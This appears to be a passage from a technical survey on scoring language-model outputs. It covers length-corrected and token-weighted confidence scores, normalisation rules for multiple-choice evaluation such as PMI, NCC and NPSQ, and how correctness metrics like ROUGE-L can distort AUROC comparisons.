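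| Mean NLL | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mean NLL predicted from length | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Residual | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Quality predicted from length | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Residual minus predicted quality | −0.75 | −0.80 |

Lower numbers mean more confidence. The long summary has a lower mean NLL than the short one, but a higher mean NLL than most summaries of its length, so the residual ranks the short one first. Adding back the quality trend puts the long summary first again, because long summaries are better on average. This last step combines an NLL with a quality grade, so the result depends on the scale of each. If the first score were a raw NLL in the hundreds, a quality grade between 0 and 1 would make almost no difference.

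Vashurin and colleagues measured the benefit by the change in PRR. They used the version without quality labels for translation and the one with labels for the other tasks. These are the average gains:

| Uncertainty score | Translation (COMET) | Translation (XCOMET) | Translation (MetricX) | Summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Mean NLL per token | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
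| Mean token entropy | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| NLL averaged over samples | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Same, per token | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The correction helped raw NLL most in translation, where the raw score had its steepest trend with length and quality had little. It did not help raw NLL on the mathematics problems. Raw NLL already assigned higher confidence to short responses there, which was roughly right because long solutions contain more errors. Mean NLL has the wrong length bias on these problems, and correcting it raised its PRR from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma. With both models, mean NLL was behind raw NLL before the correction and ahead afterwards.

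The correction did not always improve the best score. For Llama's summaries, the highest PRR of any score was 0.37 with or without it. For Finnish–English translation, the best score barely changed under COMET and got slightly worse under XCOMET with all three models, for example falling from 0.51 to 0.49 with Llama. XCOMET ratings tended to be higher for longer translations on this language pair, so subtracting the length trend also removed some real information about quality. Raw NLL improved greatly on the same pair, from 0.04 to 0.39 with Llama, but this only brought it closer to scores that were already good.

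A straight line may fit badly where uncertainty changes in stages, as Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge for multi-step reasoning. They also tried curves, but neither shape was better for every score. With Llama's translations graded by COMET, a quadratic raised the average PRR of raw NLL from 0.46 to 0.49 but lowered that of mean NLL from 0.49 to 0.43. The fit needs relatively few quality labels, since 500 labelled responses gave almost the same results as the full training set. However, the engineer has to know whether quality depends on length in the task. A line fitted to summaries is also unlikely to suit maths solutions, so a system that handles mixed requests would need several lines.

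Subtracting a length trend doesn't fix dilution. Answers B and C both have twenty tokens, so the correction changes their scores by the same amount. It also can't distinguish C from a response in which all twenty tokens have a probability of 0.88, because the two have the same length and mean.

### The lowest token probability and other quantiles

The simplest remedy for dilution is to score a response by its least probable token. The three answers then score 0.60, 0.95 and 0.10, which ranks them B, A, C. This adds almost no computation, since the program already has the token probabilities.

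But the least probable token may be unimportant, like the "of" in "density of an object". The minimum also brings back the bias against long responses, because a longer response has more chances to contain an improbable token. If each token has an independent 2% chance of a probability below 0.2, 18% of 10-token responses and 98% of 200-token responses contain such a token.

Gupta and colleagues treat the minimum as one of a family of scores. They sort the log-probabilities of the tokens and take a quantile:

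$$s_\alpha(y) = \text{quantile}_\alpha(\log p_1, \dots, \log p_L).$$

The $\alpha$-quantile is the minimum at $\alpha = 0$ and the median at $\alpha = 0.5$. A higher quantile is less sensitive to a single unlikely token, which is a drawback when that token is the answer. In a 20-token response, one token is 5% of the tokens, so any quantile much above 0.05 misses the name in answer C. At $\alpha = 0.4$, C scores 0.99 and ranks above B.

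Gupta and colleagues tested FLAN-T5, a family of small models from Google, on classification, question answering, reading comprehension and translation. Quantiles could do better than the sum or the average, but no fixed value of $\alpha$ worked well on every dataset. They therefore trained a small model that takes several quantiles as inputs and decides when to pass a question on. This was more consistent than any single formula, and it did better still when its inputs also included internal states of the two language models. Unlike the average and the minimum, it needs training examples.

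*Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar comparison for a small model that handles many tasks at once. The comparison covers the average, sum, minimum, maximum, and 0.4 and 0.8 quantiles. The 0.4 quantile, which would put C first, was only comparable to the standard rule.

### Giving important tokens more weight

The remaining schemes keep every token but change the weights:

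$$s_w(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t \log p_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t = 1.$$

With $w_t = 1/L$ for every token, this is the mean log-probability. Answer B scores 0.95 whatever the weights, because its tokens all have the same probability. Answer C's score depends on how much weight the name gets:

| Weight on the name | Score of answer C, as a probability |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 (equal weights) | 0.88 |
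| 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.525 | 0.30 |

C drops to the level of A's geometric mean, 0.73, when the name has a weight of 0.13. If the name gets too little weight, C scores higher than it does under the plain average, so bad weights can be worse than equal weights. The methods differ mainly in where they get the weights.

**MARS.** Bakman and colleagues use a second model that compares two answers to the same question. They remove one phrase at a time from the response and have this model estimate whether the shortened answer still matches the full one. If it doesn't, the phrase was important. For the answer "Mars is known as the Red Planet", removing "Mars" should matter most. A softmax turns the results into importances $u_t$ that add up to 1, and each token's weight is

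$$w_t = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_t}{2}.$$

Half of the total weight is thus shared equally, and half is divided according to importance. If the name in answer C gets all of the importance, its weight is 0.525 and C scores 0.30. If it gets none, its weight is 0.025 and C scores 0.93. Sharing half the weight equally limits the damage from a wrong judgement of importance. This matters because, at the softmax temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.05 between two phrases in the second model's output makes one about 150 times as important as the other.

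Running the second model once for every phrase would be slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a small network with 110 million parameters to find the phrases and their importances in one pass. It adds about 1.5% to the computation and memory of a model with seven billion parameters. They tested MARS with five open models on three sets of factual questions. Averaged over the models, the AUROCs were:

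| Questions | Equal weights | MARS |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Natural Questions | 0.673 | 0.696 |
| WebQA | 0.647 | 0.660 |

MARS improved on equal weights in all fifteen combinations of model and question set. On 415 medical questions the gain was much smaller, from 0.624 to 0.629. Bakman and colleagues suggest that both figures may be low partly because medical answers often need several sentences of explanation.

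They also tested how to divide a phrase's weight among its tokens. The choice matters for a name split into several tokens, like "Szymborska", when the model is unsure only of the first. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.751 whether the weight went to the phrase's most uncertain token or was spread equally across the phrase. Giving it to the least uncertain token produced 0.699, slightly below the 0.702 from weighting every token in the answer equally. Identifying the right phrase therefore doesn't help if the weight falls on a token that was predictable from the ones before it.

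**TokenSAR.** Duan and colleagues remove one token at a time and measure how similar the text remains, using a separate model that scores the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 1. A token's relevance $R_t$ is 1 minus that similarity, and its weight is its share of the total:

$$w_t = \frac{R_t}{\sum_{j} R_j}.$$

In answer C, suppose the name has a relevance of 0.60 and each of the nineteen other tokens has 0.05. Those nineteen relevances add up to 0.95, so the name gets a weight of only 0.39 and C scores 0.41. Many small relevances can therefore still dilute an important token.

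Lin and colleagues criticise the method because removing part of a word leaves a fragment that isn't a word, which can make the similarity model's scores unreliable. The method also needs one comparison per token, so longer responses take more computation. They also say the weights ignore context, although Duan and colleagues' formula includes the question in both of the texts it compares.

Duan and colleagues averaged the score over five sampled responses per question and tested it with four chat models on TriviaQA and on science questions. The mean AUROC was 0.644 for the length-normalised score and 0.678 for TokenSAR. But the raw score reached 0.675, so relevance weighting hardly improved on it. A larger gain came from a different part of their method, which lowers the uncertainty of a response when other samples resemble it. That part reached 0.727 alone and 0.724 combined with the token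 weights.

**Contextualized sequence likelihood.** Lin and colleagues take the weights for their score, CSL, from the language model itself. Transformers contain components called attention heads, each of which computes how much information to take from every earlier token. Lin and colleagues show the model its own answer with the question and ask it to decide, yes or no, whether the answer is correct. They ignore the verdict and record the attention $a_t$ from the last token of this prompt to each token of the answer:

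$$w_t = \frac{a_t}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

If 30% of the attention goes to the name in answer C, the answer scores 0.50. The attention also depends on the question. Given the same sentence about the Moon landing, the heads of Mistral 7B put more attention on the date for a "when" question than for a "who" or "what" question.

Mistral 7B has 1,024 attention heads, and many of them probably handle things like grammar. Lin and colleagues compute a separate score from each head on 1,000 questions with labelled answers, keep the ten heads with the highest AUROC and average their attention. The method adds a single pass over the prompt, but it needs access to the network's internals, so it can't be used with a hosted service that returns only token probabilities.

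They compared CSL with the other likelihood scores on three open models. These are the mean AUROCs over the models, with CoQA being a set of questions about short passages:

| Questions | Raw | Equal weights | TokenSAR | CSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.901 |
| CoQA | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.728 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.761 |

CSL did best on all three, but it had the advantage of being the only one to use labelled answers from the same question set. When Lin and colleagues chose the heads on CoQA and applied them to the other two sets, the mean AUROC was 0.891 on TriviaQA and 0.736 on Natural Questions. Both scores are still better than with equal weights, but the gain is half the original or less. They also note that the selected heads sometimes emphasise tokens a person wouldn't consider important, and that other tasks may need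 a different prompt.

All of these gains come from questions with short factual answers, where a single phrase usually decides whether the response is right. Vashurin and colleagues also tested TokenSAR on longer outputs, where it behaved much like an ordinary average. Its length slopes were close to those of the mean NLL (both were −0.26 on Llama's summaries, for example), and subtracting the trend improved both by the same amount in translation and mathematics. Before that correction, TokenSAR's average PRR on translations graded by COMET matched the mean NLL's for Llama (0.41) and was lower for Gemma (0.38 against 0.40) and EuroLLM (0.41 against 0.45). Most content words in a translation matter, so there is less to gain from giving a few of them more weight. For outputs like these, the evidence favours correcting for length over reweighting the tokens.

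## Scoring fixed candidate answers of different lengths

Many tests score a fixed list of possible answers instead of asking the model to write one. The program adds each candidate to the same prompt, scores it, and counts the highest-scoring candidate as the model's choice. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the program scores the full text of each candidate. Longer candidates tend to have lower log-likelihoods, so whether the model gets a question right can depend on the scoring rule.

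Take the question "Why does salt melt the ice on a road?" with a short wrong answer and a long right one. The log-likelihoods are invented:

| Option | Characters | Log-likelihood | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt is hot | 11 | −5.0 | −0.45 |
| It lowers the freezing point of water | 37 | −7.4 | −0.20 |

"Salt is hot" has the highest raw sum and is 11 times as probable as the right answer. Dividing each sum by the number of characters in the answer gives the right answer the highest score instead. The same predictions are therefore marked wrong under the raw sum and right under the per-character score.

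The scores can also become a confidence signal. The arithmetic software described in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* applies a softmax to the candidates' log-likelihoods, which gives each candidate's probability, given that the response is one of them. For the two options above, this gives "Salt is hot" a probability of 0.92. The same softmax over the per-character scores gives the right answer only 0.56, because dividing by length also shrinks the gap between the scores.

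### Characters, bytes or tokens

The research group EleutherAI maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program. According to EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, the program reports both "acc", an accuracy based on the raw sum, and "acc_norm", which divides the sum by the option's length in bytes, for every multiple-choice test. For English text, byte and character counts are almost the same.

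In most of their tests, GPT-3's developers divided the log-likelihood of each candidate answer by its number of tokens. EleutherAI rejected this method because the score then depends on the tokeniser as well as on the model's predictions.

The meaning of "acc_norm" varies between papers. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, describes it as dividing by the number of characters, while *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) describes it as dividing by the number of tokens.

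Dividing by characters can also change accuracy when there is no length bias to correct. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Gu and colleagues found that it slightly raised the accuracy of some models, even though "yes" and "no" are both single tokens. They call this an accident, because "yes" has one more character than "no".

### Scoring a letter instead

A different format lists the options in the prompt under the letters A, B, C and D, and compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. Each letter is one token, so the length of the options no longer affects the score. This format also needs only one run of the network instead of one per option. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes the letter as a proxy for the answer. The format also allows options such as "none of the above", which make no sense in the cloze format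 because the prompt doesn't include the other options.

However, the model now has to compare the options and match its choice to a letter, which is a separate skill. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models, which have learned only to continue text, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the eight weakest models scored close to chance with letters but above chance in the cloze format. Llama 3 70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% in the cloze format.

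Gu and colleagues also tracked the accuracy of one seven-billion-parameter model during training. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, its letter accuracy stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its cloze accuracy was informative before that point but levelled off later in training. A small model can therefore get a low letter score because it hasn't learned the format, and cloze scoring can underestimate a strong model.

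Letters introduce their own biases. *ABCD* (2026) uses synthetic nonsense questions to show that models rely to varying degrees on an option's label, its position and the examples in the prompt. *RBCorr* (2026) measures such a bias for single-token answers like "Yes" and "No". If each answer is right equally often, an unbiased model should give them equal log-probabilities on average, so the method estimates the average difference and corrects for it.

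Length can still affect the choice of letter, because the model reads the options. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested models that answer questions about images. They wrote short and long descriptions of the same birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and dishes, and varied which option was longer. On bird photographs, when the options didn't name the species, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time if all the options were long. Its accuracy fell to 45% when only the right option was short, and rose to 93% when only the right option was long. These models favoured long options, the opposite of the bias in a raw sum of log-probabilities. This preference can't come from multiplying more token probabilities for longer options, since the models answered with a letter.

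### Subtracting the score without the question

In the cloze format, dividing by length can favour a long option just because it is a stock phrase. Suppose the salt question has a third option, "It depends on a number of different factors", which is easy to predict after almost any question. It has 43 characters and a log-likelihood of −8.0, so its score per character is −0.19, slightly better than the right answer's −0.20.

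Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by subtracting the log-likelihood that the option has without the question:

$$\text{PMI}(a) = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a \mid u),$$

where $a$ is the option, $q$ the prompt with the question and $u$ a neutral prompt, such as the single word "Answer:". The result measures how much the question raises the option's log-likelihood.

| Option | With the question | Without it | PMI |
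|---|---|---|---|
| Salt is hot | −5.0 | −9.0 | 4.0 |
| It lowers the freezing point of water | −7.4 | −19.0 | 11.6 |
| It depends on a number of different factors | −8.0 | −8.8 | 0.8 |

PMI picks the right answer because the question makes the sentence about freezing about 100,000 times as probable, but hardly changes the probability of the stock phrase.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) proposed PMI for multiple choice because a correct option can lose probability to other correct answers that aren't on the list. One of its questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is right but not listed, leaving little for "Whirlpool bath". PMI subtracts the score an option gets without the question. This compensates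 for rare wording as well as length, since both make an option improbable whatever the question is.

The neutral prompt matters. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates with no prompt at all varied wildly, so they used a short piece of the task's own wording, such as "because" for questions about causes. They tested the rules on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and PMI won or tied on most of their datasets. For the largest GPT-3 model, three datasets had three different winners:

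| Accuracy (%) | Raw sum | Mean per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy are sets of science questions, and HellaSwag asks for the best continuation of a short text. Many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, so an answer's probability without the question is useful evidence, and PMI removes it. In HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong continuations. Many of them fit the topic but read oddly even on their own, and PMI removes much of this evidence against them.

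Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition between wordings explained PMI's advantage. They reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions, so that every option was scored by the probability of the same sentence and no wordings competed. If competition were the main cause, the raw sum should have become more accurate. Its accuracy rose for four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, where it went from 85.2% to 83.6%. PMI scored 89.2% on the original questions with that model. The experiment therefore supports their explanation less strongly than they conclude, although PMI's higher accuracy doesn't depend on that explanation.

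PMI can also over-correct for length, because a longer answer usually starts with a lower log-likelihood and so has more room to rise. Suppose a question asking for the capital of Australia raises the log-likelihood of "Canberra" from −9.0 to −0.5 and that of "Sydney, the largest city in the country" from −24.0 to −12.0. The gains are 8.5 and 12.0, so PMI chooses Sydney, even though "Canberra" is about 100,000 times as probable after the question.

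### Correcting whole labels

Dividing the gain by the option's length reduces this problem. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) developed such a method for classification, where a program chooses from a fixed set of labels. They had noticed that Llama 3.1 8B chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" too often when sorting questions by topic. Dividing by length alone made it choose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &".

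Their method, normalised contextual calibration (NCC), has three steps:

1. Take the geometric mean of the label's token probabilities.
2. Compute the same quantity with neutral text in place of the real input. They average the results for five inputs, including an empty string, "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum".
3. Divide the first number by the second, and choose the label with the highest result.

With a single neutral input, the logarithm of this score is the PMI divided by the number of tokens. If "Canberra" is one token and the Sydney option is eight, their log scores are 8.5 and 1.5, so the right answer scores higher.

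Earlier calibration methods mostly looked at a label's first token, which can't separate "very positive" from "very negative". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extended one of them to whole labels without taking the geometric mean. Apart from the averaging over neutral inputs, that version is PMI. They compared the rules on eight classification datasets and three multiple-choice datasets, with five solved examples in each prompt. The scores are macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives every class equal weight:

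| Model and task | Raw | Per token | PMI-style | NCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, classification | 54.2 | 54.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, classification | 56.5 | 57.6 | 24.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 43.9 | 47.2 | 30.2 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, multiple choice | 50.2 | 53.1 | 33.0 | 58.8 |

The PMI-style version did badly because short labels have a high probability even with neutral text. Dividing by that probability penalised them so much that long labels scored highest regardless of the input. NCC had the highest average for all five models tested and the lowest calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B.

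The PMI results conflict with those of Holtzman and colleagues on one dataset, CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question. Holtzman and colleagues found that PMI raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61.0% to 66.7%, whereas the PMI-style rule lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 55.7 to 34.7. The choice of neutral text may explain the conflict, since Holtzman and colleagues used "? the answer is:", which suits the task better than "Lorem ipsum". The models and the number of examples also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

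NCC didn't help everywhere. It lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B on AG News, which has four news topics, from 83.8 to 78.0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that the correction was unnecessary because the five examples already showed the model every label. The method also needs the probability of every token in every label, so it isn't practical with a service that returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

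### A prior on answer length

PMI and NCC both require extra runs of the network to score the options without the question. In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, Oostermeijer (2026) proposes a rule called Bayesian accuracy that needs no extra runs. It starts from an explicit prior over answer length, which is an assumption about how probable each length is before considering the options. It then computes each candidate's probability under this prior, which removes the linear part of the length effect.

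Oostermeijer found that dividing by length often over-corrects and creates a bias towards long answers. Bayesian accuracy had less length bias than both the raw sum and the length-normalised score across the benchmarks and numbers of prompt examples tested. A rule with less length bias doesn't necessarily pick the right answer more often. Bayesian accuracy also can't be expected to fix the "Whirlpool bath" problem, which comes from rare wording.

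### The shift caused by the question

Cho and colleagues measure how much the question contributes to the choice. For each question, they split the score gap between the two highest-scoring options into two parts. The first is the gap when an empty string replaces the question, and the second is the change that the question makes. If the first part is larger, they call the decision choice-sensitive.

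About 50% to 60% of decisions were choice-sensitive in the cloze format. The share was 20% to 40% both with letters and in a hybrid format that lists the options in the prompt but scores their full text. Dividing by length didn't reduce the share. A choice-sensitive decision can still be right, but the model might have picked the same option without the question.

Their alternative, the normalised probability shift by the question (NPSQ), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026:

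$$\text{NPSQ}(a) = \frac{\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a)}{-\log P(a)} = 1 - \frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{\log P(a)}.$$

Here $P(a)$ is the option's probability without the question. In the letter and hybrid formats, the list of options stays in the prompt for both terms. The numerator is a form of PMI. The denominator is the largest value the numerator can reach, because a log-probability can't be above zero. NPSQ therefore measures how much the question raises the option's log-probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

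Using the invented log-likelihoods from before, and the same neutral prompt for every rule, the three scores are:

| Option | PMI | PMI per token | NPSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt is hot | 4.0 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| It lowers the freezing point of water | 11.6 | 1.66 | 0.61 |
| It depends on a number of different factors | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Canberra | 8.5 | 8.50 | 0.94 |
| Sydney, the largest city in the country | 12.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

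All three rules give the correct answer to the salt question, but only the last two give Canberra. PMI and NPSQ are easy to confuse. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) describes PMI in words as one log-likelihood divided by the other, but its formula correctly divides the probabilities. NPSQ uses the ratio of log-likelihoods, which it subtracts from 1.

Cho and colleagues tested the scoring rules by replacing one wrong option with an irrelevant sentence. When that sentence was "Hello, everyone.", Llama 3.1 8B chose it on 93% of HellaSwag questions under the raw sum, and accuracy fell by 54 points. They wrote a longer greeting, which thanks the audience and introduces a project update, to exploit length normalisation. It was chosen on 41% of ARC-Challenge questions under the length-normalised score. Under NPSQ, either greeting was chosen less than 0.2% of the time.

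These greetings are easy cases for NPSQ, because a science question barely changes the probability of a greeting. They don't show how well NPSQ handles wrong options that fit the topic, like Sydney. Accuracy on the original questions is more informative. NPSQ scored higher than the raw and length-normalised rules in the cloze format, but slightly lower in the letter and hybrid formats. On MMLU with letters, 14.1% of all answers were choice-sensitive and right, while 9.6% were choice-sensitive and wrong, so removing the influence of the options also removed some useful information.

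### Comparisons across models and tasks

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared scoring rules by how well they help developers follow a model's progress during training. They used 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish, 26 models with two billion parameters, and three with seven to nine billion. They checked whether scores rise steadily during training and are clearly above chance, and whether the ranking of models stays stable. For each choice in the test setup, they compared pairs of setups that differed only in that choice and counted how often each option won.

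For the small models, character normalisation won only 55% of its comparisons, and most of its advantage came from separating scores from chance. PMI won 66% of comparisons on that measure but only 18% on whether scores rise steadily. For the larger models, PMI's win rate for separating scores from chance fell to 17%, and character normalisation remained the preferred rule overall. These percentages count wins between setups, so they don't show how much accuracy changes. Qian and colleagues call the differences between scales suggestive because there were only three larger models.

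The format had a larger effect than the normalisation. The cloze format won 76% of its comparisons for the small models and 61% for the larger ones, while the letter format's win rate rose from 20% to 38%. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that models have to learn the letter format.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested PMI and length normalisation on their image questions, where the original bias favoured long options. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on birds, again without species names:

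| Rule | Right option is short | Right option is long |
|---|---|---|
| no correction | 26.6% | 93.4% |
| PMI | 46.5% | 74.5% |
| length normalisation | 41.9% | 85.8% |

Both corrections helped when the short option was right and hurt when the long option was right. Averaged over the two cases, PMI gained only 0.5 points and length normalisation gained 3.9. A fixed correction moves every choice in the same direction, so its net benefit depends on how often the short option is right.

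The result for length normalisation does not seem to fit the study's formula, which divides each log-probability by the option's length. Dividing negative numbers this way should favour long options, but the study reports the opposite effect, which would occur if the program divided positive scores, as logits often are. The figures are therefore poor evidence about the ordinary per-token or per-character average, although they show that a correction can reduce one kind of error while increasing another.

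### Which rule to use

Gu and colleagues compared four rules on ten tests in the cloze format: the raw sum, division by tokens, division by characters, and PMI. The table shows the share of their 15 models for which character normalisation or PMI gave the highest accuracy, and the rule they recommend:

| Test | Characters best | PMI best | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 100% | 0% | characters |
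| ARC-Easy | 87% | 0% | characters |
| MMLU | 47% | 53% | characters |
| CommonsenseQA | 33% | 53% | PMI |
| ARC-Challenge | 33% | 67% | PMI |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 100% | PMI |

They preferred normalising by characters for MMLU because PMI needs extra computation and had no clear advantage there. For each model, their recommended rule was on average at most 1.1 points behind the best rule. The difference between answer letters and the cloze format was much larger, at 25 points for Llama 3 70B.

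The raw sum is the right choice when all the options have the same number of tokens, as with "yes" and "no". It also suits short answers with one accepted spelling, such as numbers, if the aim is a real probability and the program includes an end marker. Dividing the sum by the number of characters is a reasonable default for ordinary phrases and text continuations. A program that compares story endings within one model can also use the per-token mean, as *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) does.

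PMI is most useful when the right answers have unusual wording, provided the neutral prompt resembles the task. It works poorly when an option's own fluency is evidence, as in HellaSwag, or when the options differ greatly in length. NCC suits a fixed set of multi-token labels that the examples in the prompt don't fully cover. NPSQ is better for finding out whether a model used the question than for getting the highest score with listed options. Bayesian accuracy is worth trying when length is the main concern and extra runs would take too much compute.

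*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) recommends listing the options under letters and not normalising for models that follow instructions. For base models, it recommends leaving the options out of the prompt and normalising. When it isn't clear whether a model has learned the letter format, Gu and colleagues run both formats and report the higher score.

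## How response length distorts tests of confidence signals

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing two letters. Freely written answers need a more elaborate correctness function, and every AUROC depends on the labels that function assigns. The function can have its own length bias. If it tends to mark long answers wrong, and the confidence score also tends to be low for long answers, the two will agree even if the score is unrelated to whether the answers are right.

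### Marking answers in free text

Santilli and colleagues sort correctness functions into three families. Word-overlap metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Embedding metrics, such as BERTScore, use a neural network to turn both texts into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. In the third family, a language model judges whether the two texts agree.

Most of these functions return a grade between 0 and 1, so the researcher has to choose a pass mark. Published studies have used 0.5, 0.3 and a range of values from 0.1 to 1.

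ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap metric, shows how length gets into the labels. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer is the precision, and divided by the number of words in the reference it is the recall. The usual grade, F1, combines the two. Suppose the reference is "Jane Austen" and an answer of $n$ words contains both names. The recall is 1, the precision is $2/n$, and

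$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{n} \times 1}{\frac{2}{n} + 1} = \frac{4}{n+2}.$$

With a pass mark of 0.5, a correct answer passes only if it has six words or fewer. "Jane Austen wrote Emma" scores 0.67. "The novel Emma was written by the English author Jane Austen" scores 0.31 and fails, although it would pass at 0.3. Scoring by recall alone gives both sentences full marks, but it does the same for an answer that lists five novelists including Austen.

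Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that most reference answers in common question sets have only one or two words. They also found a fault in widely used software for the translation metric BLEU. The software returns zero if either text has fewer than four words, so "Jane Austen" would score zero even against an identical reference.

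### A score that only counts words

Here are eight invented answers to different questions, each with a two-word reference. The wrong answers share no words with their references.

| Words in answer | Actually right? | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at 0.5 | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | right | 0.70 |
| 5 | yes | 0.57 | right | 0.60 |
| 20 | yes | 0.18 | wrong | 0.95 |
| 30 | yes | 0.13 | wrong | 0.90 |
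| 3 | no | 0 | wrong | 0.65 |
| 4 | no | 0 | wrong | 0.40 |
| 22 | no | 0 | wrong | 0.50 |
| 25 | no | 0 | wrong | 0.30 |

The confidence score in the last column is higher for the right answer than for the wrong one in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.94. Ranking answers only by length, shortest first, puts the right answer ahead in 8 of the 16 pairs, which is no better than guessing.

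ROUGE-L marks the two long right answers as wrong, which leaves two answers labelled right and six labelled wrong. Under these labels, the good score ranks only 7 of the 12 pairs correctly, and its AUROC drops to 0.58. The word count ranks 10 of the 12 correctly and its AUROC rises to 0.83, so a researcher who trusted these labels would choose word count over the better signal.

### Random errors and shared errors

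Labelling errors don't always do this. Santilli and colleagues proved that errors unrelated to the confidence score only push its AUROC towards 0.5. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

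If both shares are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and one of 0.70 as 0.66. The factor $a + b - 1$ depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every signal, and the better signal scores higher as long as the factor is positive. A small test can still rank the signals in the wrong order by chance.

When the errors depend on the score, they distort each signal's AUROC differently. If the correctness function wrongly passes high-confidence answers or wrongly fails low-confidence ones, the measured AUROC is too high. In the table above, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.67. Random errors at those rates would have left the word count's AUROC at 0.5 and lowered the good score's only to 0.79.

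Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words, like length, could affect both the score and the correctness function, since an unusual word can raise the model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference.

### The effect on published rankings

Santilli and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice by testing eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness functions, on four sets of factual questions and four open models of about seven billion parameters. They prompted the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", the kind of answer that scores poorly on ROUGE-L against a two-word reference.

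They also had four people label each of 450 answers from one of the models. The judge models' labels agreed best with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a pass mark of 1. Most of the other overlap and embedding metrics agreed poorly, and their best pass marks varied between question sets.

The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness function. Raw sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes moved the most. Two baselines that only counted tokens or characters were competitive under the overlap and embedding metrics but came last under the judges.

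Raw sequence probability falls with every added token, and ROUGE-L F1 falls with every word beyond the reference, so older results that favour raw probability need re-examining. Santilli and colleagues suspect that this shared length bias inflated raw probability's ranking in the first LM-Polygraph benchmark, from 2023. They also list a study by Duan and colleagues among those that used ROUGE-L F1 with a pass mark of 0.5. Raw probability beat the length-normalised score in that study, and the shared bias could account for some or all of the gap. Testing this would require new labels for the same answers.

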